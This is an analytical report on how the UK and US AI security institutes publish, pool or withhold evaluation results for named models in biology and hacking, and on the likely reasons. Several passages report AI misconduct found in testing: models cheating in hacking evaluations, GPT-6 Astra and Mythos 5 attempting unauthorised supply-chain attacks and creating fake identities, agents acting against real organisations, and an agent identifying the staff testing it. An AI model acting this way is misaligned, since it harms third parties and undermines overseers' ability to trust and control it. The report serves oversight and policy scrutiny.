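Since the o1 report, governments have published far more about hacking than about biology. UK AISI now gives exact hacking scores for named models, but it pools its biology results without naming the models. CAISI also names models, but in its own public reports it assesses Chinese ones. For sensitive biology, those reports measure whether a model answers but not whether the answer is right. The two institutes have also published one more joint report, on the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

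### Results without names

UK AISI left out the names of models in its first technical results, which came out before the joint reports. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act independently, and it published the headline results in May. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the models could supply knowledge with both good and harmful uses in some fields but struggled in others, and even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards. The institute also said it had tested a frontier model before release, but didn't name it.

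The institute named Sonnet and o1 later that year, but it again left models unnamed in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the announcement from the institute's parent department, DSIT, describes the report as the first in a regular series.

UK AISI's Trends Report includes many numbers but doesn't identify the models or companies behind them, because the institute wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. Many of the report's charts plot the best score so far, so the line rises only when a model beats every earlier one. The charts place models by release date, so someone who follows the industry could probably match some of the jumps to particular products.

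The institute also withheld information about its methods for high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". In 2024, it gave no reason for leaving out its biology findings on Sonnet and o1.

### The British biology figures

The institute tested biology and chemistry with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. It put the same kind of question to people with PhDs or equivalent experience and reported the models' results relative to theirs. In 2022, the models stood at −0.4 in biology, and by 2025 the best had reached +0.6. Those figures can't be gaps in percentage points, because the experts scored only 38% and nobody can score 40 points less than that. They make sense as proportions:

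relative score = (model's score − experts' score) ÷ experts' score

On this reading, the models' share of correct answers rose from about 23% to about 61%. The approximate percentages in the last column below use the same formula.

| Test | Experts' score | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | 60% better than the experts, or about 61% |
| Advice on biology experiments that go wrong | 44% | Almost 90% better, or about 83% |
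| Advice based on images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | First beat the experts in mid-2025 |

The image tasks mimic questions a novice might ask in a laboratory, such as whether a dish of bacteria is contaminated. The institute gives the experts' three scores without even saying which task each belongs to.

UK AISI also tested whether models can write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI models scored each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant that it lacked at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, around the time of the o1 report, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible. Models were weaker at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences in online databases but often failed to join them in the correct order.

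The most informative result is that non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The institute doesn't give either group's success rate, however, so readers can't tell how much the models raised the probability of success. For example, the same odds ratio could mean that 20% of the internet group and about 54% of the model group succeeded, or 2% and about 9%.

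Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. UK AISI has commented only briefly on the second step, saying that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. This may be because more persistent novices consulted the model more and would have done better anyway. The institute hopes to release more of these results.

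A health ministry that wanted to know about o1 would find better evidence in other government publications since 2024 than in the o1 report, because some of that evidence concerns novices. But the ministry couldn't tell whether any of it applied to o1.

UK AISI also withheld the models' names when it published its safeguard tests. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in "Model A" and more than seven hours in "Model B", which was released six months later. A hospital or university that wanted the better-protected model could not tell from these results which one to buy.

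The hacking results in the Trends Report are also anonymous, but UK AISI explains more about how it got them. For example, two weeks of work on the agent software raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points. The improved software also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the old version needed. The institute has published the framework it uses to build and run such tests.

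### British hacking scores for named models

In April 2026, UK AISI started publishing detailed hacking results for individual American models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the institute soon reported that the model could carry out a long attack by itself.

The main test in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent has to break into. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag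 challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the institute warned that the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because nobody defends the test networks and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm.

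The institute then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which solved 71.4% of expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview's score was about four points lower than in April, perhaps because the institute had changed the set of tasks. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts.

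By May, UK AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" three times, one more than in the earlier results.

Ten attempts are too few to measure small improvements. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap as large as three successes against six would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The successes on "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, are stronger evidence that the newer version had improved. The developer had kept working on the model under the same name, so someone who read only the April results would underestimate it.

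The May post shows how much UK AISI is willing to explain about its hacking tests. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model keeps that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

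The institute also disclosed weaknesses in its method. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test was too easy to measure the model's limit. The institute also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which lowers the scores but lets it compare old models with new ones. Outsiders can't rerun the private tasks, but they can use these details to judge how far to trust the trend.

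In July 2026, the institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so some scores may be too high.

### What GPT-6 Astra did without being asked

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra that concern the model's conduct more than its skill. According to the summary in UK AISI's list of posts, Astra launched unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real targets rely on.

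The public had already heard about similar behaviour from OpenAI, which released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety document for the model, on 3 September. The security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the system card describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks and created fake identities, but OpenAI's launch announcement omits those findings.

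In August 2026, UK AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own routine hacking tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The test involved seven models and 122 runs on two cyber ranges. In October, the institute named Mythos 5 as the model that had pursued a supply-chain attack.

However, the institute publishes more slowly than it tests. The British AI minister said in October that it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. In late November, the institute's list of posts included no evaluation of that model.

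### American reports on Chinese models

CAISI's own public evaluations, from September 2025 to July 2026, cover Chinese open-weight models. In the first, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. President Trump's AI Action Plan required the government to evaluate foreign AI systems, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a political conclusion in NIST's announcement, saying that "American AI dominates".

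The political purpose affects which models the public learns about, but it doesn't make the scores wrong. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. DeepSeek's figures suggested that the model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, which also used non-public tests, estimated the gap at about eight months.

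Of the five subjects in that evaluation, only hacking is sensitive. The others are software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered a similar range and again included hacking but no test of dangerous biology.

CAISI gives an exact score for each named model on each benchmark, then combines them into one number for its ability. The method comes from school examinations. It estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task, so that

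chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point lead that means about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

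This also pools results, but across tasks, while UK AISI's trend lines pool them across models. Some of the scores are partly estimated. CAISI's table gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 32% on a set of 285 hacking challenges, but the testers ran only some of the challenges and used the same method to estimate results for the rest.

The fullest of these reports is CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI tested hacking with ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Models try to turn each flaw into a working attack and earn points for every stage they reach. GLM-5.2, a Chinese company's model, scored 21.4%. The report also gives exact scores for three American models, Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1%), GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Mythos Preview (57.2%).

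CAISI covered biology in much less detail. It reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. The test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy". CAISI estimated detail by counting how many keywords from each question's list appeared in the reply. A wrong answer that used the right vocabulary would therefore look more dangerous than a short, correct one.

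CAISI also described the report's hacking safeguard test in more detail than its biology one. For hacking, it said it used 30 malicious requests, listed the activities they covered, and explained that it tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model. For biology, it said only that it used "select sensitive biological queries" in a private benchmark, without giving their number or specific topics.

CAISI published this assessment on 8 July, a month after Trump's order on testing. The instruction to stop publishing may therefore have come only after July, or officials may have made an exception for Chinese models.

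### The joint report on Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, the US and UK institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, their first joint report on a named model since the one on o1, published 19 months earlier. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week before the report and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes tested only the model's hacking ability. They used a small number of benchmarks, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

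Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly above GLM-5.2's score in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

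The institutes named the Chinese models in their text but combined the leading American ones into an average, which was 28.5 steps on the attack "The Last Ones". They also said, without naming them, that the most capable models had finished the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Readers of the British post from May could guess that Mythos Preview was the model that finished six times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* focused on the comparison between countries, which the published averages suit well.

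The institutes tested Kimi K3 only after its release, unlike Sonnet and o1. As of late November 2026, UK AISI's list of posts included no joint report with the Americans since the o1 report on either an unreleased model or any American model.

### How the publications compare

The table covers tests of what models can do. It also includes CAISI's biology safeguard test because that test is the closest thing to a recent American biology result.

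| Publication | Domain | Model named? | Score | Tasks shown? | Method shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, May 2024 | Hacking, chemistry and biology | No | Headline results | Not in full | In outline |
| Joint reports on Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Biology, American tests | Yes | Exact | Yes, public benchmark | Yes |
| Joint reports on Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Biology, British tests | Yes | None | No | No |
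| Joint reports on Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Hacking | Yes | Exact | American yes, British partly | Yes |
| UK AISI, Trends Report, 2025 | Chemistry and biology | No | Pooled, relative to experts | No | Partly |
| UK AISI, Trends Report, 2025 | Hacking | No | Pooled | Partly | Partly |
| UK AISI, April and May 2026 | Hacking | Yes | Exact | Described | Yes |
| CAISI on Chinese models, 2025–26 | Hacking | Yes | Exact, some estimated | Mostly public benchmarks | Yes |
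| CAISI on GLM-5.2, 2026 | Biology safeguards | Yes | Exact, but for willingness to answer | No | Barely |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, 2026 | Hacking | Yes, but leading American models averaged | Exact | Public benchmark and a described range | Yes |

The institutes have often published named models' exact scores on private hacking tasks. UK AISI did so for Sonnet and o1 in 2024 and for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026, and the 2026 scores were much more alarming.

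No published government result shows how well a named model answers private questions about biology. The reports either name the model but use public laboratory questions, as in the American tests of Sonnet and o1, or use private questions without naming the model, as in the Trends Report. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 comes closest, with a named model and private questions, but it doesn't measure whether the model knows the answers. CAISI's reports also include general science benchmarks with some biology, but those scores cover physics and chemistry as well.

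None of these publications gives a score for any model, named or anonymous, on knowledge of nuclear or radiological weapons, or prints the full text of a high-risk biology task. For named models released after o1, they also give no biology scores comparable to the 2024 LAB-Bench results, so readers who want to know what a particular new model can do in a laboratory have to rely on its developer or on private researchers.

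UK AISI published two posts on biology in October 2026. One assesses a safeguard for specialised protein models, in which developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. The institute found that filtering worked but that its effect might not survive further training. The other post describes a test of whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Developers sometimes restrict access to such tools, and a capable agent might get around the restriction by making a copy. Neither post covers how much a general-purpose model knows about weapons.

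## Why were sensitive domains left out or withheld?

The gaps have several causes, because the institutes decided separately which subjects to test, which material to use and what to publish. The Network mostly chose harmless subjects because its members wanted to compare their methods, and probably also because ten governments can share less than two can. UK AISI didn't explain in either report why it left out its biology findings on Sonnet and o1, but the most likely reason is fear of helping someone misuse a model.

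The institute had adopted a general policy on secrecy nine months before the Sonnet report. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) set out the institute's aim to publish a selected portion of its results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". The institute also kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Under this policy, the decision not to publish biology findings "at this time" could have been made to protect company secrets, national security or the integrity of the tests, or to withhold dangerous content.

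Researchers outside government have suggested further reasons, and the Network's members gave their own for the joint exercises. These reasons would lead the institutes to hide different things, so each reason can be checked against what the institutes did.

### Fear of helping an attacker

Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, gave the plainest official reason in *Our First Year*, published the week before the Sonnet report. They wrote that the institute couldn't release all its results because the results "often contain sensitive material".

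This justifies secrecy only if a publication could teach an attacker something hard to find elsewhere, and if that danger outweighs the value to defenders and the public. A test question that describes a step in making a weapon can meet this standard, as can a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. The case for hiding scores is weaker, though Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, argues that leaked results could point malicious groups towards lines of research they had thought unpromising. She also warns that a forecast of what a future model could do might tempt them to steal access to it.

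UK AISI revealed less about biology than about hacking, and less about its private tasks than about public ones, as would be expected of an institute with this worry. *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute's hacking work at length, including a set of more than 80 automated tests and plans for simulated company networks. For "dual-use science", research that can both help and harm, the institute added only a footnote explaining that it would not cover the details.

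UK AISI published exact, alarming hacking scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026, which is evidence against a general fear of publication. But the same openness may be riskier in biology. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, so information about hacking helps defenders too. US AISI and UK AISI noted in the Sonnet report that a model that finds weaknesses automatically can also help developers release safer software. Research on pathogens also helps defenders, but protecting a population from a new disease takes much longer than updating a program.

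UK AISI has always been willing to publish some biology scores. In February 2024, it reported that language models had gone from about 5% to 60% on 101 microbiology questions in two years, without naming the models. The Trends Report of December 2025 gave much more detail but also didn't link scores to models. A criminal would need that link to choose the most useful model.

UK AISI is also willing to describe alarming results in general terms. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute said it had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. That is more alarming than a middling score on laboratory questions, but an attacker couldn't learn from it which system to use or how to get past its safeguards.

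None of this explains why the institute couldn't publish a reassuring sentence about Sonnet, such as "no better than existing models". One possible reason, which UK AISI hasn't given in these documents, is that publishing only reassuring results would reveal the dangerous models. Suppose an institute tests ten models and finds two of them dangerous. If it publishes the other eight results, anyone can work out which two are dangerous. To prevent that, it needs a rule of withholding the reassuring results too. The identical sentences in the Sonnet and o1 reports would fit such a rule.

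### Secrecy law

Governments know things about weapons and hostile groups that the law doesn't let them share freely, and a test can reveal that knowledge. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the institute's work on "risk modelling", which means tracing how a model's abilities could lead to real harm and designing tests around those paths. The institute wrote that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about the paths and the people who might follow them. It considered the use of such information an advantage of state testers over private ones. The Star reported that the institute's staff include weapons inspectors, code breakers and people from the intelligence agencies.

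If secrecy law were the main cause, the largest gap would be in nuclear weapons, and governments that already exchange intelligence would share more with each other than with the rest of the Network. The nuclear gap fits this explanation, since President Biden's memorandum assigned that subject to the Department of Energy.

The sharing is harder to observe, but analysts expected it to follow existing alliances. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argued in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that methods for testing national-security risks might be best kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have secure systems. They expected these tests to often involve classified information. Of the Network's ten members, only Australia, Canada, the UK and the US belong to Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes New Zealand.

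Secrecy can even limit what an institute tells a model's developer. UK AISI wrote in the same October post that it was still working out how to disclose findings to a developer that might relate to national security.

But "at this time" is an odd way to describe a legal ban. The institute also later published pooled biology results from its private questions, so at least some of its biology work could be made public once the names were removed. Secrecy law also can't explain why the Network avoided biology altogether, because anyone can download a test such as LAB-Bench.

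### Protecting the companies

Developers provide their unreleased models voluntarily, so the institutes have good reason not to upset them. UK AISI gives a code name to each main AI company and each pre-release test, and only people on a named list can see the details. It also applies the government's existing rules for commercially sensitive information.

Thurnherr warns that if an institute mishandled a company's information, the company might stop sharing it. She suggests that the British and American institutes ask two questions before giving anything to the Network:

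- Could the information include something that belongs to a company?
- Could it help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security if it leaked?

If both answers are no, they should share it. If either is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, although they might still share it with a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions. Using this method, Thurnherr would keep test results from the Network before a model's release but decide case by case afterwards. Adan and colleagues make the related point that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they knew the results would be shared widely.

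This explains the Network's choice of models fairly well, since anyone can download Llama 3.1, Mistral Large or Gemma 2 and test them without the developer's permission. But the Network didn't give this reason, and in 2025 it withheld the names even of open models, whose developers couldn't withdraw access. That looks more like a convention against ranking companies than a contractual duty. UK AISI had followed the same convention in May 2024, when it published results for five public models with colours in place of their names, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024).

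Confidentiality is a poor explanation for why UK AISI published no biology scores. Anthropic gave both institutes access to the same Sonnet model, and US AISI published biology scores for it. UK AISI published the model's hacking scores and reported that a known attack made it comply with most harmful requests, which was probably more embarrassing for Anthropic than an average biology score would have been. A special clause about biology in the British agreement could explain the difference, but neither institute has mentioned one.

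Some joint tests may never have become public, possibly because of confidentiality. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the institute had conducted "several joint testing exercises with the US government". Three publicly known tests fit that date: the Sonnet test, the o1 test (which the institutes may already have started), and the Network's first exercise. These may be all of them, but there could be others.

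Thurnherr expects institutes to benefit less from keeping companies friendly if they gain the power to demand information. Ilott and Leung reported that the British government planned to establish its institute in law, but the institute's access to models still depends on voluntary agreements.

### Keeping the tests useful

Memorised answers can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model can solve 40 out of 100 tasks without having seen the answers, and 30 of the 100 then leak into its training data. If it memorises those 30, it gets them all right, plus 40% of the other 70. Its score rises to 58, even though it is no better at solving new tasks.

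An institute that wanted to keep its tasks out of training data would keep them private in every subject, harmless or not, and publish the scores, since scores don't reveal the questions. UK AISI did this with its hacking tests of Sonnet and o1. In the Sonnet report, the institutes gave the risk of tasks appearing in training data as one reason for writing private ones.

The evidence that leaks had actually raised Sonnet's scores was thin, partly because the people rating the tasks had known which were private.

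Besides leaking through training data, test questions can be exposed during a test, when they pass through the developer's own computers. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that companies won't log them. It also wants to agree with companies on how much to reveal about its methods, so that they can trust the results without seeing everything. It is also concerned that someone might manipulate a future AI system into failing particular tests, which would make it look safer than it is.

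Models can also find out about the people testing them. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed-off part of the institute's research platform. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The need to protect tests is a good reason to withhold tasks on any subject, sensitive or not, but it doesn't justify withholding scores. It therefore can't explain why UK AISI published no biology results for Sonnet or o1.

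### Learning to test together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said it chose easy subjects for its first exercise because it wanted to compare methods.

The premise for leaving out sensitive domains is that institutes can't compare results on dangerous subjects until they can get the same result on a simple one. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, pointed out that governments hadn't agreed on what counts as a "frontier" model or a "secure" system, or on the steps of a test. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institutes had tested, objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes.

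If this was the real reason, the members would care more about why scores differed than about the scores themselves, and they would test harder subjects as their methods improved. They did both. The technical teams met every week and traced Singapore's low arithmetic score to its cause, and within a few months the Network had added hacking to its tests.

But the members could have learned the same lessons from biology. US AISI had just used LAB-Bench on Sonnet, and one of the benchmark's question sets, on faults in laboratory instructions, has only 108 multiple-choice questions. Three institutes could have run it and compared their settings, as they did with school arithmetic. The wish to align methods explains why easy, public material was good enough, but not why the members preferred arithmetic to biology.

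Convenience may be part of the reason, since arithmetic answers can be checked without an expert such as a biologist. The US government had also made other arrangements for sensitive subjects, including the all-American TRAINS Taskforce. NIST announced the taskforce's creation on the day the Network launched, in the same fact sheet as the results of the arithmetic exercise.

### Too little time, immature methods

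The institutes had to test Sonnet and o1 before the companies released them. UK AISI's account of its process gives an idea of how much it could do in that time.

| Level of testing | What it includes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days to run, one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored prompts, new attacks, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
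| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks |

The institute starts with quick tests and does more only if the results are worrying or surprising. Testing a model at all three levels could take well over a month. The institute called this system a work in progress and wrote that a key difficulty was doing rigorous work on a tight schedule.

Lack of time is a good explanation for the subjects that the institutes never tested. Uplift studies and proper studies of how well a model helps people write scam messages both need volunteers, careful design and weeks of work. The institutes openly listed both among the gaps in their testing. Some direct tests would also be dangerous, so UK AISI uses safer substitutes and then has to show that they measure the right thing.

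Lack of time is a poor explanation for leaving out findings that UK AISI already had. By late 2024, the institute had been testing models on biology for about a year. To save time, its staff write and approve a draft of the results report before they get access to a model, so they should have had most of a biology chapter written in advance.

UK AISI also published results in other subjects despite doubts about their quality. In the Sonnet report, it published software and reasoning scores with a warning that its staff hadn't run some tasks the intended number of times and might have counted some technical faults as failures by the model. Both institutes planned longer tests after release, but two years later UK AISI still hasn't published biology scores for either model.

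### Ten governments instead of two

A joint test can only use material that every participant is allowed to see. A larger group is more likely to include a member who lacks security clearance, secure computers or the others' trust.

Thurnherr argues that sharing with more parties makes a leak more likely. If each government had a 2% chance of leaking a given secret in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% for two governments and 18% for ten. In practice, some governments protect secrets less well than others, and a leak by any one of them exposes the secret. Adan and colleagues suggested that new members might have weaker cybersecurity, and proposed a tiered Network in which only core members would see everything the group shares.

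The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes left members room to withhold results. They planned to run joint tests and share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to engage countries "at all levels of development", which favours subjects that a new institute can work on. Kenya, for example, contributed fraud tasks and Kiswahili tests in 2025, but would have found it difficult to take part if the exercise had required expertise in nuclear physics.

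The record seems at first to fit this explanation. The two-country tests covered biology, hacking and safeguards, while the ten-member group began with arithmetic and reading. The British and American institutes again worked as a pair in 2026, when they assessed Kimi K3 on hacking. UK AISI reports that it has also made arrangements with single countries, agreeing in May 2026 to share research findings with the Australian institute and issuing a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June. Germany takes part in the Network only through the European Union.

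But nine participants tested hacking together in July 2025. They used public tasks and open models, so nobody had to share secrets. The size of the group therefore limits which material can be used more than which subjects can be tested. Size also can't explain the British biology gap, which arose between two close allies. With so few joint tests, it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of purpose, because the Network was both larger than the US–UK pair and set up for a different job.

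### Changing politics

Governments have also changed what they want from these tests, and in 2025 the American institute and the Network both dropped "safety" from their names. If politics had caused the gaps, they would have opened or widened around then.

The main gaps date from before Joe Biden left office and the British institute dropped "Safety" from its name. UK AISI withheld its biology findings in November and December 2024, and the Network chose arithmetic that same autumn. Officials at the Network's launch already knew that American policy might change. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that President-elect Trump had vowed to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. But an American election doesn't obviously explain why a British institute would withhold results that its American partner was publishing.

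National interests also influenced the project before Trump returned to office. CSIS advised the US to keep its lead in the Network because the practices the Network developed would mostly affect American companies. At the launch, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said her institute was "not in the business of stifling innovation", according to Jackson.

Politics explains much of what happened later. CAISI examined Chinese models because of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and press reports say it stopped publishing in 2026 on instructions from White House officials. This is the clearest case of a government telling an institute to stop, and the reported reason was a new executive order, not danger from any particular result.

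The change of name had no such effect in Britain, where the institute then published more about hacking than ever. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency and better public understanding as the reasons for publishing the Trends Report. Leung, who in 2024 defended withholding some results, called the report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on the pace of AI, according to DSIT.

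### Is the secrecy excessive?

People disagree about whether governments should publish scores, model names and their reasons for leaving out or withholding results, and about whether more governments should see sensitive results in private. Few people argue that governments should publish instructions for testing a model on weapons.

In November 2024, the Network's members agreed that assessments of AI risk should be transparent and reproducible. Keeping a model anonymous or a score unpublished doesn't fit that standard, though some secrecy may be necessary.

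CSIS compares the institutes to the American agency that crash-tests cars and rates them out of five stars. The ratings give buyers simple, free information and give manufacturers a reason to build safer cars. CSIS thinks the institutes could do something similar for AI as they mature, and that companies could advertise good results. This would be impossible if the institutes kept hiding the names.

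UK AISI considers the science too young to certify a system as safe. A crash-tested car stays the same, but a developer can change a model after the test, and users can find new ways around its protections. These are good reasons not to issue a safety rating, but they don't apply to publishing a score with a warning, as the institutes did for Sonnet and o1.

Withholding numbers also causes mistakes. For the virus-recovery protocols, UK AISI published only an odds ratio of 4.7. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which would be about right only if success was very rare without a model. The two groups' success rates would have shown how much more likely success was with a model, and it's hard to see how publishing them would have helped anyone make a virus.

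Other researchers want the institutes to share more with each other, regardless of what they publish. Adan and colleagues argue that sharing some results would prevent duplicated work and keep governments informed even when only a few have access to a model. They suggest secure channels like those governments use to exchange information about money laundering. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls the Network one of the most promising international efforts on AI but asks whether a collaborative body can govern a technology so closely tied to national security and competitiveness.

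Thurnherr warns that institutes that rely on each other's work could end up with a "monoculture", in which everyone repeats the same mistake. This risk of sharing too much is a reason for each institute to run its own tests, but it doesn't justify hiding the results.

The institutes have good reason to withhold tasks, jailbreak methods and anything close to a weapon. They have less reason to withhold every score, and even less to give no explanation. UK AISI could have said that it doesn't publish biology results for named models, which would have told attackers nothing about Sonnet. It later did something similar when it gave a reason for withholding some methods from the Trends Report.

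### How well each explanation holds up

Comparison with hacking and with the American results rules out all but two explanations for withholding the British biology findings: fear of misuse and national-security secrecy. Fear of misuse is more likely, because UK AISI later published biology results without model names. The two overlap, since an institute may classify a finding because it could help an attacker.

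| Explanation | Who gives it | What it explains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication could help an attacker | UK AISI, in general terms; Thurnherr | Hidden tasks and jailbreaks, and probably the biology findings | Strong for tasks and methods; likely but unconfirmed for scores |
| Secrecy law | UK AISI, in general terms; Adan and colleagues | Missing nuclear tests and limits on sharing between governments | Strong for nuclear weapons; possible for British biology |
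| Company confidentiality | UK AISI, in general terms; Thurnherr; Adan and colleagues | Tests that stayed private, and probably the Network's use of open models | Moderate; weak for biology |
| Leaks into training data | US AISI and UK AISI | Private tasks in any subject | Strong for tasks; irrelevant to scores |
| Learning to test together | The Network; CSIS on the need for common methods | Easy public benchmarks in the first exercise | Strong for material; incomplete for subject |
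| Short time and immature methods | Both institutes | Missing uplift studies and untested hacking skills | Strong for untested subjects; weak for withheld findings |
| A larger, more varied group | Thurnherr and Adan and colleagues, on the risks of wider sharing | The Network's reliance on public material and avoidance of weapons | Moderate; hard to separate from the Network's purpose |
| Political change | White House officials, according to press reports | CAISI's focus on Chinese models and its silence in 2026 | Strong for the US since 2025; weak for the 2024 gaps |
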